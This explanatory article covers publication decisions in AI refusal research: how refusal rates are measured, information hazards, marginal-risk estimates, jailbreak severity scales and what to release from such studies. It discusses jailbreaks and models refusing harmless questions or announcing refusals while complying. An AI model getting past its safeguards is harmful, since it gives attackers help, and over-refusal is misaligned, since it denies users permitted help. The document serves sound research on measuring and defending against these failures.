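# What to publish from research on AI refusals: prompts, refusals and harmful completions

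## What a study of refusals produces

A refusal is a reply in which an AI chat model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and similar harms, and researchers measure how reliably that training works. They send harmful requests to a model and record the replies. If they have access to the model's internals, they also record the numbers it computes while processing each request. A study produces requests, replies, labels, software and sometimes altered copies of a model. Other scientists need much of this material to check the work or build on it, but a few items could give a malicious reader the help that the model declined to give. Each team therefore has to decide what to publish with its paper.

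### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of text, and at that stage a harmful question is just more text to continue. Developers then train it further on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes it, the examples mix ordinary instructions, paired with useful answers, and harmful prompts, paired with refusals. Training minimizes

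$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply the model should imitate, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each next piece of that reply. No term in the formula concerns harm. The model learns to refuse because somebody put refusals in the data $\mathcal{D}$, and it takes surprisingly few of them: citing earlier experiments, the paper reports that a share of about 5% is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts.

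Developers usually take further steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes further training toward the values in a written constitution, and mentions paid workers who choose between replies, rate their safety and attack the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that reason at length before they answer, which helps them follow the company's policies.

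A refusal that a user sees may not come from the model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists trained refusals as one layer of protection, alongside system-wide classifiers and offline detection. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models through a commercial interface for *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a safety filter blocked the request in 2% of cases, and they got an error message instead of a reply. A filter that returned a polite refusal would have been harder to spot. Researchers can avoid such filters by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

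A model can do more than refuse a harmful request or fully comply with it. A harmful completion supplies the harmful content requested. A mixed answer declines in part and supplies some of that content. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar reply to a harmless question, in which a model objects that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggests ways to do it. A safe completion helps within safety limits, for instance by giving a general overview where older training would have produced a flat refusal. OpenAI has trained its models to favor such replies since GPT-5.

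Li and colleagues found that models often announce a refusal and then do the task, or agree to it and then don't do it, so they classed each reply by what it delivered, not by its opening words. Safe completions are hard to classify even with that rule. Li and colleagues would count one as non-compliance, since the user did not get what they asked for. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts replies into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and would probably count the same reply as safe compliance. Two teams could therefore publish different refusal rates for the same replies.

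### How researchers run the study

Researchers first choose which requests to send. Li and colleagues drew 200 from two existing collections, one built for safety testing and one of real user conversations, and spread them over 14 categories of harm. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe counterparts, most of which differ from the safe versions by a few words. They used both kinds because a model that refuses everything would look perfect on unsafe questions alone. The choice of requests largely determines the resulting numbers. OpenAI builds its main safety test around conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

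Next the team collects replies. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request another time. Some teams remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, as Al Hasan and Biswas did for 21 open-weight models and more than 7 million replies. Others sample several replies to each prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) drew four replies to each of about 9,000 prompts in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* and graded each reply separately. Repeated sampling takes more computation, but it can detect when a model refuses a request only some of the time, such as four times out of five.

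Then a judge, human or machine, labels each reply as refused, complied or mixed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that openly available tools for detecting refusals lag well behind proprietary models. The simplest method, searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", can miss many refusals. Röttger and colleagues read one Mistral model's replies to their unsafe prompts and classed 87.5% as refusals and 9% as mixed. Phrase matching classed only 67% as refusals. GPT-4, used as a judge, classed 67.5% as refusals and almost none as mixed, and it declined to label 11 especially vile replies from another version of the model.

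Judges have improved since. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on whether a model had complied, it matched the human label on 95 of 100 replies. Cohen's kappa was 0.857, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the improvement is uneven. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label every reply from 21 models. The judges gave nearly the same refusal rates on harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.990), but their rates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. One Llama model complied with 0.11% of harmful prompts according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Most of the disagreement concerned replies with disclaimers or partial help. The labels are therefore least trustworthy on harmful completions and mixed answers, which are also the replies that teams are most reluctant to show.

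The team computes its rates from the labels. A refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of replies, and a careful study reports separate rates for harmless and harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that the models they tested complied with harmful requests 21% of the time, 17% fully and 4% in part, with rates for individual models ranging from 8% to 38%. Across the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, refusing harmless requests had essentially no correlation with safety on harmful ones. One model refused about 41% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark but still complied with about 12% of the harmful ones.

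Some studies of open-weight models also measure activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. A refusal direction is a pattern in these activations that is associated with refusing. Researchers estimate it as the average difference between the activations on requests the model refuses and those on closely matched requests it answers. The direction is a vector, a list with one number for each activation in a layer.

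*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, which builds on a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, to test whether models refuse dangerous requests by the same internal process as questions they lack the facts to answer. GPT-4o-mini drafted pairs of prompts, one for each kind of refusal. The team added a matched answerable version of each prompt and filtered the results, which left 213 sets of four. They read the activations at the last position of each prompt, before the reply begins. The directions for the two kinds of refusal overlapped strongly, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The team kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, so the result describes clear-cut refusals and may not hold for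 borderline ones.

A measurement that takes less work scores each prompt by how probable it is that the reply will open with "I can't". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) checks this score against 11,000 labeled replies from a small Llama model. About 88% of the refusals open this way, but the score separates refused prompts from answered ones only moderately well, at 0.764 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

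### An invented study

The following study is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A team sends each of 400 harmful requests to two models, five times per model. Model A is hosted, so the team can reach it only through its developer's service. Model B is open-weight. Each model gives 2,000 replies, for a total of 4,000.

| | Refusals | Harmful completions | Mixed answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
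| Model A (hosted) | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Model B (open-weight) | 1,900 | 60 | 40 | 2,000 |

Neither model gives a safe completion. Model A refuses 100% of the prompts and model B refuses 95%. B gives harmful completions to 3% of the prompts, or 5% if mixed answers count as failures.

The table doesn't show how B's 60 harmful completions were spread across requests. They could come from 12 requests that failed all five times (3% of the requests), which would suggest a gap in the training on a few topics, or from 60 requests that failed once each (15%), which would suggest general unreliability. Only the labels of individual replies can distinguish these patterns. The table also doesn't show whether model A itself produced all 2,000 refusals or a filter in front of it produced some of them.

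### The artifacts and their uses

An artifact is anything a study could release besides the paper, and it may include material the paper leaves out. For example, Röttger and colleagues quoted no harmful completions in their paper because the content was graphic, but they put all the replies in a public repository.

| Artifact | In the invented study | What a scientist does with it |
|---|---|---|
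| Aggregate tables | Counts for each model | Compares models and follows changes over time |
| Compliance labels | 4,000, one per reply | Recomputes the rates, finds which requests fail |
| Refusals | 3,900 replies | Studies wording and stated reasons, checks the labels |
| Prompts | 400 requests | Repeats the test on other models |
| Code | Sampling scripts, the judge's instructions | Reruns the study, swaps in another judge |
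| Internal vectors | A refusal direction, for B only | Studies how refusing works inside the model |
| Edited weights | Altered copies of B, if the team makes any | Tests what causes refusals, separates inability from refusal |
| Harmful completions and mixed answers | 60 and 40 replies | Checks the hardest labels, rates severity, trains filters |

Refusals are more useful to research than their sameness suggests. Li and colleagues read the refusals as well as counting them, and found that 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from the OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024, but had nearly disappeared from those companies' models two years later. Prompts and code are useful mostly for repeating a study. Li and colleagues collected replies to a partly different set of 262 prompts and found nearly the same pattern of refusal styles.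 They also had a second judge from another company apply the same instructions to their 100 test replies.

Researchers can have legitimate reasons to edit a model's weights. Son and colleagues trained their altered models to refuse better, so that both kinds of refusal came from a known method. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, for testing. The finished Claude Opus 5 refuses to run a covert political influence campaign, so its response doesn't show whether it could. Anthropic therefore gave the task to the helpful-only version and found that it was far from able to run one on its own.

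Other scientists who doubt a label need the harmful completions more than any other artifact. Al Hasan and Biswas, for example, report that one of them read 50 replies on which the two judges had disagreed, and agreed with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. A reader cannot agree with both judges on a reply they labeled differently, so the two counts should total at most 50. Either the hand check used broader labels than the original comparison or there is a mistake somewhere, and other scientists would have to look at the replies to find out which.

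### Dual use and information hazards

Nearly everything in the table is dual use, meaning that people can use it for protection or science and also for harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even their scheme for classifying refusals is dual use. It could help an adversary understand how models decline requests, and it could equally help a developer write better refusals. Yuan and colleagues also apply the term to prompts that seem legitimate but could be harmful depending on how much operational detail the reply contains.

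The other term common in debates about publication, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Several of his subtypes fit the artifacts of a refusal study quite well. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the working instructions in a harmful completion. An idea hazard needs no details, because a capable person can work them out from the general approach or just from knowing that the thing is possible. A paper's main finding can therefore carry that risk even if every artifact is withheld. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to an especially potent item among things already public. Even if all 400 prompts were available online, a list of the ones on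 which model B failed would save an attacker some searching.

Bostrom catalogues ways information can do harm and says he does not weigh them against its benefits, so calling an artifact an information hazard is not by itself an argument for withholding it. His definition also covers only true information, and compliance labels do not show whether a reply is true. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, and *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* has a separate category for compliant replies that are wrong. Labeling a reply as compliant does not test whether its instructions work, so some of model B's 60 harmful completions may be of no use to an attacker.

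## Estimating how much a publication would help an attacker

Publishing a reply that contains dangerous information may do no damage if the same information is already in libraries. The quantity to estimate is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do without it. Developers apply the same idea to whole models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for choosing which dangers the company tracks, and one is that a risk be "net new". A research team can apply the idea to a single reply, but it has to specify who the attacker is and what that person already has.

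### Four steps

The team first specifies the kind of attacker it has in mind, because a full-time fraudster and a bored teenager have different skills and budgets, and a document that is useless to one may be valuable to the other. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends writing down the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires, and the abilities of different attackers, from novices to highly capable organized groups. The Forum wrote this for cyberattacks, but the same notes make sense for any harmful request.

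The next step is to establish the baseline, which is what this attacker can already do with resources such as search engines, textbooks, existing software and other AI models. A team can measure what other models provide by sending them the same request. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes such a check. After a reported jailbreak led to the brief suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that several weaker models could reproduce the same demonstrations. Fable 5's safeguards may still have failed, but the failure gave an attacker little that a weaker model would not.

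The third step is to state what the artifact adds to the baseline. It may add information, or it may only save time, money or skill. The fourth is to weigh that addition against what defenders and scientists gain. The attacker's side can be written as

$$\Delta R=\sum_{g} n_g\left(p_g^{\text{release}}-p_g^{\text{baseline}}\right)h_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of would-be attackers in group $g$, the two $p$ terms are the chances that one of them succeeds with and without the release, and $h_g$ is the harm of a success. Nobody can fill in these numbers with much confidence. The formula is still useful for seeing which groups drop out: if a release barely changes a group's chance of success, it adds little risk from that group, however large or hostile the group is. The exception is a harm so severe that even a tiny change matters.

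### What tips the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that make a publication more useful to attackers or to defenders. They wrote after OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish a software flaw once the vendor has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these arguments carry over. A software flaw often has a cheap and complete fix that reaches everybody within weeks, but other weaknesses don't. For example, in 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems.

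On the attacker's side, they consider whether the attacker would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from other attackers. They also consider whether the attacker would read and understand the publication, and how much money and further knowledge acting on it would take. Because of these factors, the people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. Under the formula, the release adds little for the most expert attackers, whose baseline is already high, or for the least able, who fail with or without it.

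Which attackers a publication helps depends on what is published. A new scientific insight helps highly capable people who were close to reaching it themselves. Code mostly helps less capable people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and trained model weights help those who can't afford the training. A team that publishes its method but withholds its code therefore protects mainly against less skilled attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe add that this protection may not last, because a publication without tools often prompts other people to build them.

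Defenders also have to be able to use what a publication contains. They may already know it, or too few people may work on a solution. There may be no solution, or it may cost too much to distribute. In refusal research, how easily a fix can be distributed depends heavily on the model. When a hosted model fails on a request, its developer can retrain it or add a filter, and every user gets the change at once. Nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model. The developer of model B in the invented study can release a better version, but the old one stays on the computers of everyone who downloaded it. Retraining also doesn't change replies the model has already given, so if one describes a fraud that works, the fraud will still work after the model is trained to refuse.

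Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication harms security more than it helps. They leave out the scientific benefits of publishing and say that a full assessment would have to include them. They also had in mind misuses such as faked text and voices, which are hard to defend against because they exploit the ordinary ways people trust each other. A hosted model's failure to refuse is closer to a software flaw, so their pessimism seems too strong for a paper that reports such a failure, but it fits a published harmful completion much better.

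### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which turns part of this reasoning into scores. It rates jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) on four axes, based on how much they would help someone planning a cyberattack.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
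| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or attack types it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The user does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
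| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns expertise in cyberattacks, and ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Anthropic lowers the capability gain if a technique produces many answers and only some of them work, because the attacker needs an expert's judgment to pick the good ones.

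The sum of the four scores determines the level: CJS-0 (none, also called informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0, whatever its breadth or ease of use. Otherwise, assessors may raise the level given by the sum, for example when one output is severe enough by itself or when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

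Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can, and treats the jailbreak as serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

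The Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, has since proposed a similar system for the whole industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, version 1.0 also has four ratings, each from zero to three, and a baseline that moves as models improve. The Forum says ordinary platform policies and standard security ratings should deal with a jailbreak rated zero, but stresses that such a jailbreak isn't necessarily harmless. It advises against relying on the system while it collects comments.

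Both proposals leave out how the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can operate a company's live systems by itself. Scores for ordinary software flaws also leave out deployment, and according to the newsletter, US federal agencies have stopped using them to set repair deadlines.

Anthropic made the scale for cyber jailbreaks, and nobody has tested it on research artifacts. The rule of checking capability gain first, and stopping if there is none, works as well for a table or a reply as for a jailbreak. The total score transfers less well because it describes how dangerous a jailbreak is, not how much a paper adds to the danger. A team can get closer to marginal risk by scoring the artifact twice, once as if it stays private and once as if it appears online. Discoverability will usually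 change the most, because publication moves a technique known only to a discreet research team from the bottom of that axis to the top. Releasing ready-made code would also raise ease of weaponization. The scale has no axis for benefits, so it can't help with the fourth step.

### Three artifacts from the invented study

Take an attacker with no specialist training who can use a search engine, open an account with a hosted model and download model B.

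An attacker who reads the table of refusal rates learns to try model B first, because it refuses less reliably than model A. This is of some use, but the attacker could learn as much in an afternoon by sending both models a few requests, and the table contains no instructions. On the CJS approach, the capability gain is zero and scoring stops. Companies choosing a model learn that B is less reliable, and B's developer learns that there is a problem to fix. This assessment could change if the team broke the table down so finely that each row described one request, because the table would then be close to a list of the questions that B answers.

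A single refusal adds even less, because it shows only that one wording failed once, which anyone can find out by sending the same prompt. Its scientific value is also small, since refusals are useful mainly in bulk, as in Li and colleagues' counts of the reasons models give. But because a single refusal helps an attacker so little, even a small benefit justifies releasing it.

One of B's 60 harmful completions is harder to judge. Suppose B gave a harmful completion in one of five tries at the request behind it. If B's true failure rate on that request is one in five, an attacker who downloads B and repeats the request will need five tries on average ($1/p = 5$) to get a harmful completion. Five replies are too few to establish the rate, and a standard 95% interval runs from under 1% to over 70%. Even near the bottom of that range, the attacker needs only a few hundred automated tries on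 a machine that nobody monitors. So if the attacker would think of the request unaided, publishing this completion saves them little more than a small amount of computing time.

That reasoning depends on B being freely available. If the completion had come from a hosted model whose developer has since fixed the problem, the attacker could no longer produce another one, and the published copy might be the easiest to get. The risk also depends on what the team says about the reply. Language models produce many confident instructions that don't work, and an untrained attacker can't tell which ones do. If the team published the completion with a note that an expert had found it accurate, the attacker would know to trust it. An accuracy rating can therefore add more risk than the text it describes. The subject of the completion matters too. For a common type of scam, the baseline is high and each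 success does limited harm. For a weapon that could kill thousands, $h_g$ is so large that a slight increase in the chance of success outweighs almost any benefit from showing one reply.

One completion also gives other scientists very little. It lets them check one label out of 4,000, but to check the reported rate of harmful completions they would need all 60 of them and a sample of the refusals. For the most dangerous subjects, the risk of publishing a single example in a paper therefore outweighs its scientific value.

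### How much science gains

Researchers in this field disagree most about the benefits of jailbreak papers. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, Rando argues that most of them teach very little. The first ones showed that safety training could fail, and how. Since then, he writes, many authors have competed for slightly higher success rates by varying well-known attacks. His evidence is that researchers who test a model's robustness still use one of the early automated attacks rather than its slightly improved successors. He also sees little value in showing that a small change to an attack defeats a patch, since patches are known to leave the underlying weakness in place. He thinks a paper is worth writing if it breaks a defense that people had claimed was robust, finds a new kind of vulnerability, or examines new kinds of systems such as agents.

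Rando includes replies from colleagues. Some said that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but thinks the same people could learn as much by working on more promising problems. Others doubted that researchers can judge the importance of their own work. Still others pointed out that deployed systems have become harder to break. Rando accepts this and attributes most of it to the growing complexity of closed products, which also makes them harder to evaluate.

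A stronger reply is that repeating a measurement has value even when the method is old, because one evaluation of a safeguard is weak evidence. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) shows through several case studies that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) says that non-rigorous evaluation has often held back progress in adversarial ML as a whole.

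Comparing models also requires testing them under the same conditions. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organization FAR.AI describes running the same attacks on four leading models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. Developers' own reports could not have shown this gap, because they usually compare a model with its predecessor. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a similar tracker from the startup Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks and also finds large differences.

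But this reply defends measurement, which doesn't require publishing new attacks. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs a jailbreak benchmark, wants attacks that other people can regenerate and check, sorted into stable categories. The first version of its benchmark used only public, widely known attacks, and it still found that none of the 39 models it tested scored as well under attack as on its ordinary safety test. Rando's criticism therefore has little force against a study like the invented one, which sends plain requests and counts refusals, but considerable force against a team that cites the need for measurement to justify releasing a new variant of a known jailbreak.

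### "This is already public"

Teams often defend a release by saying that the material is already public. This argument holds when the attacker in question could already find the same material, in an equally usable form, with about the same effort. For example, if the 400 prompts in the invented study come unchanged from a well-known public collection, posting another copy gives an attacker nothing new. A recipe on a popular website meets this condition for almost everyone, while one in an old technical journal meets it for a trained chemist but perhaps not for a teenager.

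The estimate also has to distinguish a public capability from a public jailbreak technique. On the CJS scale, a capability that anyone can already get from other tools lowers the score to zero, while a technique that anyone can look up gets the full score for discoverability. A public technique that unlocks a rare capability is therefore close to the worst kind of jailbreak. Publishing one more paper that mentions it may still be justified, since withholding the paper would protect nobody.

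The defense fails when the team has done useful work on the public material. Mitchell reports that a technique can count as severe under Anthropic's draft if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task, even when it supplies nothing new. A list of the public prompts that drew harmful completions from model B, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, meets that description because attackers without it would have to repeat the team's 2,000 queries and read or classify the replies. Software that automates the search would save them the same work on the next model.

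FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Developing a working attack still cost $58 for the weakest of the four models and, by FAR.AI's estimate, would probably cost more than $14,000 for the strongest, if such an attack exists at all. These sums are a rough minimum for what a finished attack would save its readers, because they don't count the skill of the people who built it. The saving for the weakest model is small enough that calling the attack "already public" is nearly true, but for the strongest model that would be plainly false, even if every part came from a public forum.

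Small releases can also add up. Imagine a harmful task that takes a novice 100 hours, and a series of papers that each cut the remaining time by 5%. After $k$ papers the task takes

$$T_k = 100 \times 0.95^{\,k}$$

hours. The first paper saves five hours, and its authors can fairly call that minor. After 20 papers the task takes about 36 hours, and the authors of the twentieth can say that they saved less than two. A moving baseline makes this hard to notice, because each new paper is compared with a world that already contains all the earlier ones. Every release could get a score near zero while the total effect was large.

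Shevlane and Dafoe would let researchers take into account what attackers could discover for themselves, but not argue that another group will soon publish the same thing or that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every team used the arguments they reject, nothing could be held back. In the GPT-2 dispute, for example, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of the model to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that withholding the original was therefore pointless.

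Taken literally, their rule conflicts with the Log4Shell example, which gets a zero only because the information is already public. The zero seems right for an exact copy of something easy to find, since no decision by the field could make it secret again. For a release that makes public material somewhat easier to use, the field-wide question is the better test, because the field can still avoid reducing the effort an attacker needs. That question also exposes a common inconsistency, in which a team may tell reviewers that its jailbreak is an important advance and then, in the ethics statement, call it a minor variation on published work. If the variation is minor, the risk of releasing it may be small, but so is the scientific benefit that was supposed to justify the risk.

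## Deciding on prompts, refusals and harmful completions

A common rule for publishing the text of a refusal study is to release the prompts and the refusals and to withhold the harmful completions. The argument for it has five premises:

1. A harmful completion can contain help that a reader could use to do harm.
2. Most scientific claims about refusal depend on a reply's label and don't need its text.
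3. A prompt expresses a wish to do something harmful without supplying the means.
4. A refusal doesn't supply the means either.
5. The labels are accurate enough to separate the refusals from everything else.

If all five premises are true, withholding the completions removes most of the risk and does little harm to science, and releasing the rest adds almost no risk. The fifth premise is easy to overlook, because a team that has just labeled 4,000 replies can come to assume that all the refusals are harmless. Each premise has exceptions, and they call for different precautions.

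### Harmful completions and their labels

The first premise is only that a completion *can* help someone do harm. Many can't, but finding out which ones can takes an expert in each subject, and a team that studies refusals is unlikely to have both a chemist and a fraud investigator. If the team withholds all the completions, it doesn't have to check each one.

Some harmful completions can do damage without being accurate. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six chat systems for short first-person texts justifying the online abuse of a woman, such as tracking her location. An abuser could send such a text as it stands, and it contains no procedure that could fail. Nearly every completion in their study could therefore help someone do harm, whereas technical instructions could do so only if they work.

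The same study shows that a team can establish a lot from labels alone. It included 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except that one version described the woman as a partner and the other as a stranger or acquaintance. ChatGPT 5.2 supplied the requested text 4.4 times as often in the partner version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 10.8 times as often. Anyone with the labels can recompute both ratios without reading the replies. The team favored scenarios in which failures had already occurred, so the ratios don't describe prompts in general.

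But the paper also makes a claim that labels can't support. Claude failed to refuse 54 of 1,600 prompts, and 43 of those 54 replies were mixed answers, which the paper calls "warning plus compliance". The paper reports that the mixed answers sampled typically called the behavior wrong, then used the language of care and openness between partners, and ended with the justification the prompt had asked for. A reader would need the replies to check this pattern, but the paper only paraphrases them. The second premise is therefore true of claims about how often models refuse, which include most headline results, but false of claims about what the failures look like or how bad they are.

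### Release decisions in three studies

Two other studies from 2026 made different choices about what to publish. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) wanted to restore safe behavior in reasoning models that had partly lost it during later training. They told each model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and reply, discarded whatever a safety filter flagged, and trained the model on the rest. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) investigated why models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. They trained models on differently worded versions of the same refusals.

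| Study | Published | Not published | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Code, refusals, benign reasoning, small sets of added model weights | New harmful prompts (the study wrote none) | The released replies "carry minimal misuse risk" |
| Kim and Kim | Code, evaluation prompts, results | Detailed validation data | Possible misuse, or easier access to unsafe content |
| Lyu and colleagues | Prompt template with example values, codebook, analysis code, counts | Filled-in prompts, harmful completions, mixed answers | Release would create reusable material that enables harm |

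The first of these decisions follows the usual rule and hinders research very little. All the prompts came from existing public collections, so another team can get them there and repeat the work.

Kim and Kim's decision to withhold their validation data has a greater downside. By validation data they appear to mean the replies that people labeled to test the automatic judge, including a set of 120 that was half compliance and half refusal. If so, a skeptic would need the withheld data to test the fifth premise. They partly make up for this by reporting that a second judge (GPT-5.1) and a manual audit supported the same overall trend in safety.

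Lyu and colleagues withheld the most, and their reason for withholding the filled-in prompts is the hardest to accept. The paper prints the template's fields with an example for every option: five relationships, four kinds of abuse, four histories of consent and four ways of resisting. A reader can combine these into all of the study's 320 scenarios. Four of the six systems refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, so somebody who wanted such a text would hardly need the exact wording, but other scientists need it for an exact replication. The paper's data statement also doesn't mention the study's 3,027 refusals, which would have been the easiest text to release under the usual rule.

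Li and colleagues, by contrast, say they released all their code and data. Taken literally, that includes the replies in which models at least partly complied, about 670 out of 3,200. Careful researchers evidently disagree about the rule, and a team that follows it should give reasons that fit its own material.

### When the prompt is the hazard

A prompt can itself contain harmful material. For example, a user may paste in a half-finished procedure or a piece of malicious code and ask the model to correct it. Publishing that prompt gives readers most of what the user already had, even if every model refused to help. Prompts from real conversations probably have this problem more often than short requests written for a test, and they can also contain names and other private details. Automatic searches can find long prompts, code and personal data, but someone still has to read the results.

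A prompt with no technical content can also be hazardous if it reliably gets an answer. Lyu and colleagues took every prompt that a system had answered and sent it to that system again in new sessions. Claude answered 52 of its 54 prompts again on the same day and all 54 a week later. ChatGPT answered 137 of its 142, then 140. A list of those prompts would be an attention hazard. The team also withheld the table that breaks down failures to refuse by the combination of all four scenario features, which contains no prompts but could have helped readers find the same weak spots. Withholding this material protected little in this study, since four other systems answered almost everything. It would matter more for a harmful request that every available model normally refuses.

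The risk is that readers can match the prompts to the labels and see which prompts produce harmful completions, which neither file shows alone. A team can prevent this by replacing each prompt in the label file with a random code. Readers can then still see how often each model failed, and whether model B's 60 harmful completions came from 12 requests or from 60, but they can't look up which requests those were.

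Releasing the refusals can undo this precaution. If the team posts all of model B's refusals, sorted by prompt, any prompt with fewer than five is one that B failed to refuse at least once. The team could instead pick 300 prompts at random from those that B refused at least once, and publish one refusal for each. B gave 100 replies that weren't refusals, so it can have failed all five times on at most 20 of the 400 prompts. A reader therefore can't tell which of the 100 missing prompts B failed to refuse, if any. This isn't worth the trouble for everyday scams, because anyone can download B and run the prompts. It may be worthwhile for the most dangerous subjects, although leaving those prompts out altogether is simpler.

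### What a refusal can give away

Kim and Kim divide a refusal into a stock statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale. They wrote two versions of each rationale, one that named the act the user had asked about and one that used only a general phrase such as "this kind of behavior". They trained separate models on the two versions and tested them on harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a good model should answer, and on openly harmful requests, which it should refuse.

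| Llama-3.1-8B after training | Specific rationales | Generic rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Answered harmless questions (XSTest) | 80% | 66% |
| Answered harmless questions (OKTest) | 72% | 60% |
| Complied with harmful requests (AdvBench) | 4% | 3% |
| Complied with harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | 5% | 2% |

The specific rationales made the model much better at recognizing harmless questions, but also made it comply with slightly more harmful requests. A team that removed the detail from refusals as a precaution would therefore make the data worse for training. Naming the act in a refusal also reveals nothing new if the prompt is published beside it.

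A refusal can be risky when it explains more than it needs to. It may identify which step of a plan is the dangerous one, or explain why the plan wouldn't work. A determined user can use the second kind of explanation to correct the plan.

Li and colleagues call a refusal that contains substantive material an "executed alternative". The model doesn't do what the user asked but supplies other information or guidance, which still counts as non-compliance. This material is usually harmless, such as safety advice or a support line. But their automatic judge was less reliable at identifying these refusals than at deciding whether a model had complied at all. It agreed with the human labels on 83% of refusals, with a kappa of 0.605, compared with a kappa of 0.857 for compliance. A team can't rely on such a judge to pick out the refusals that somebody should read.

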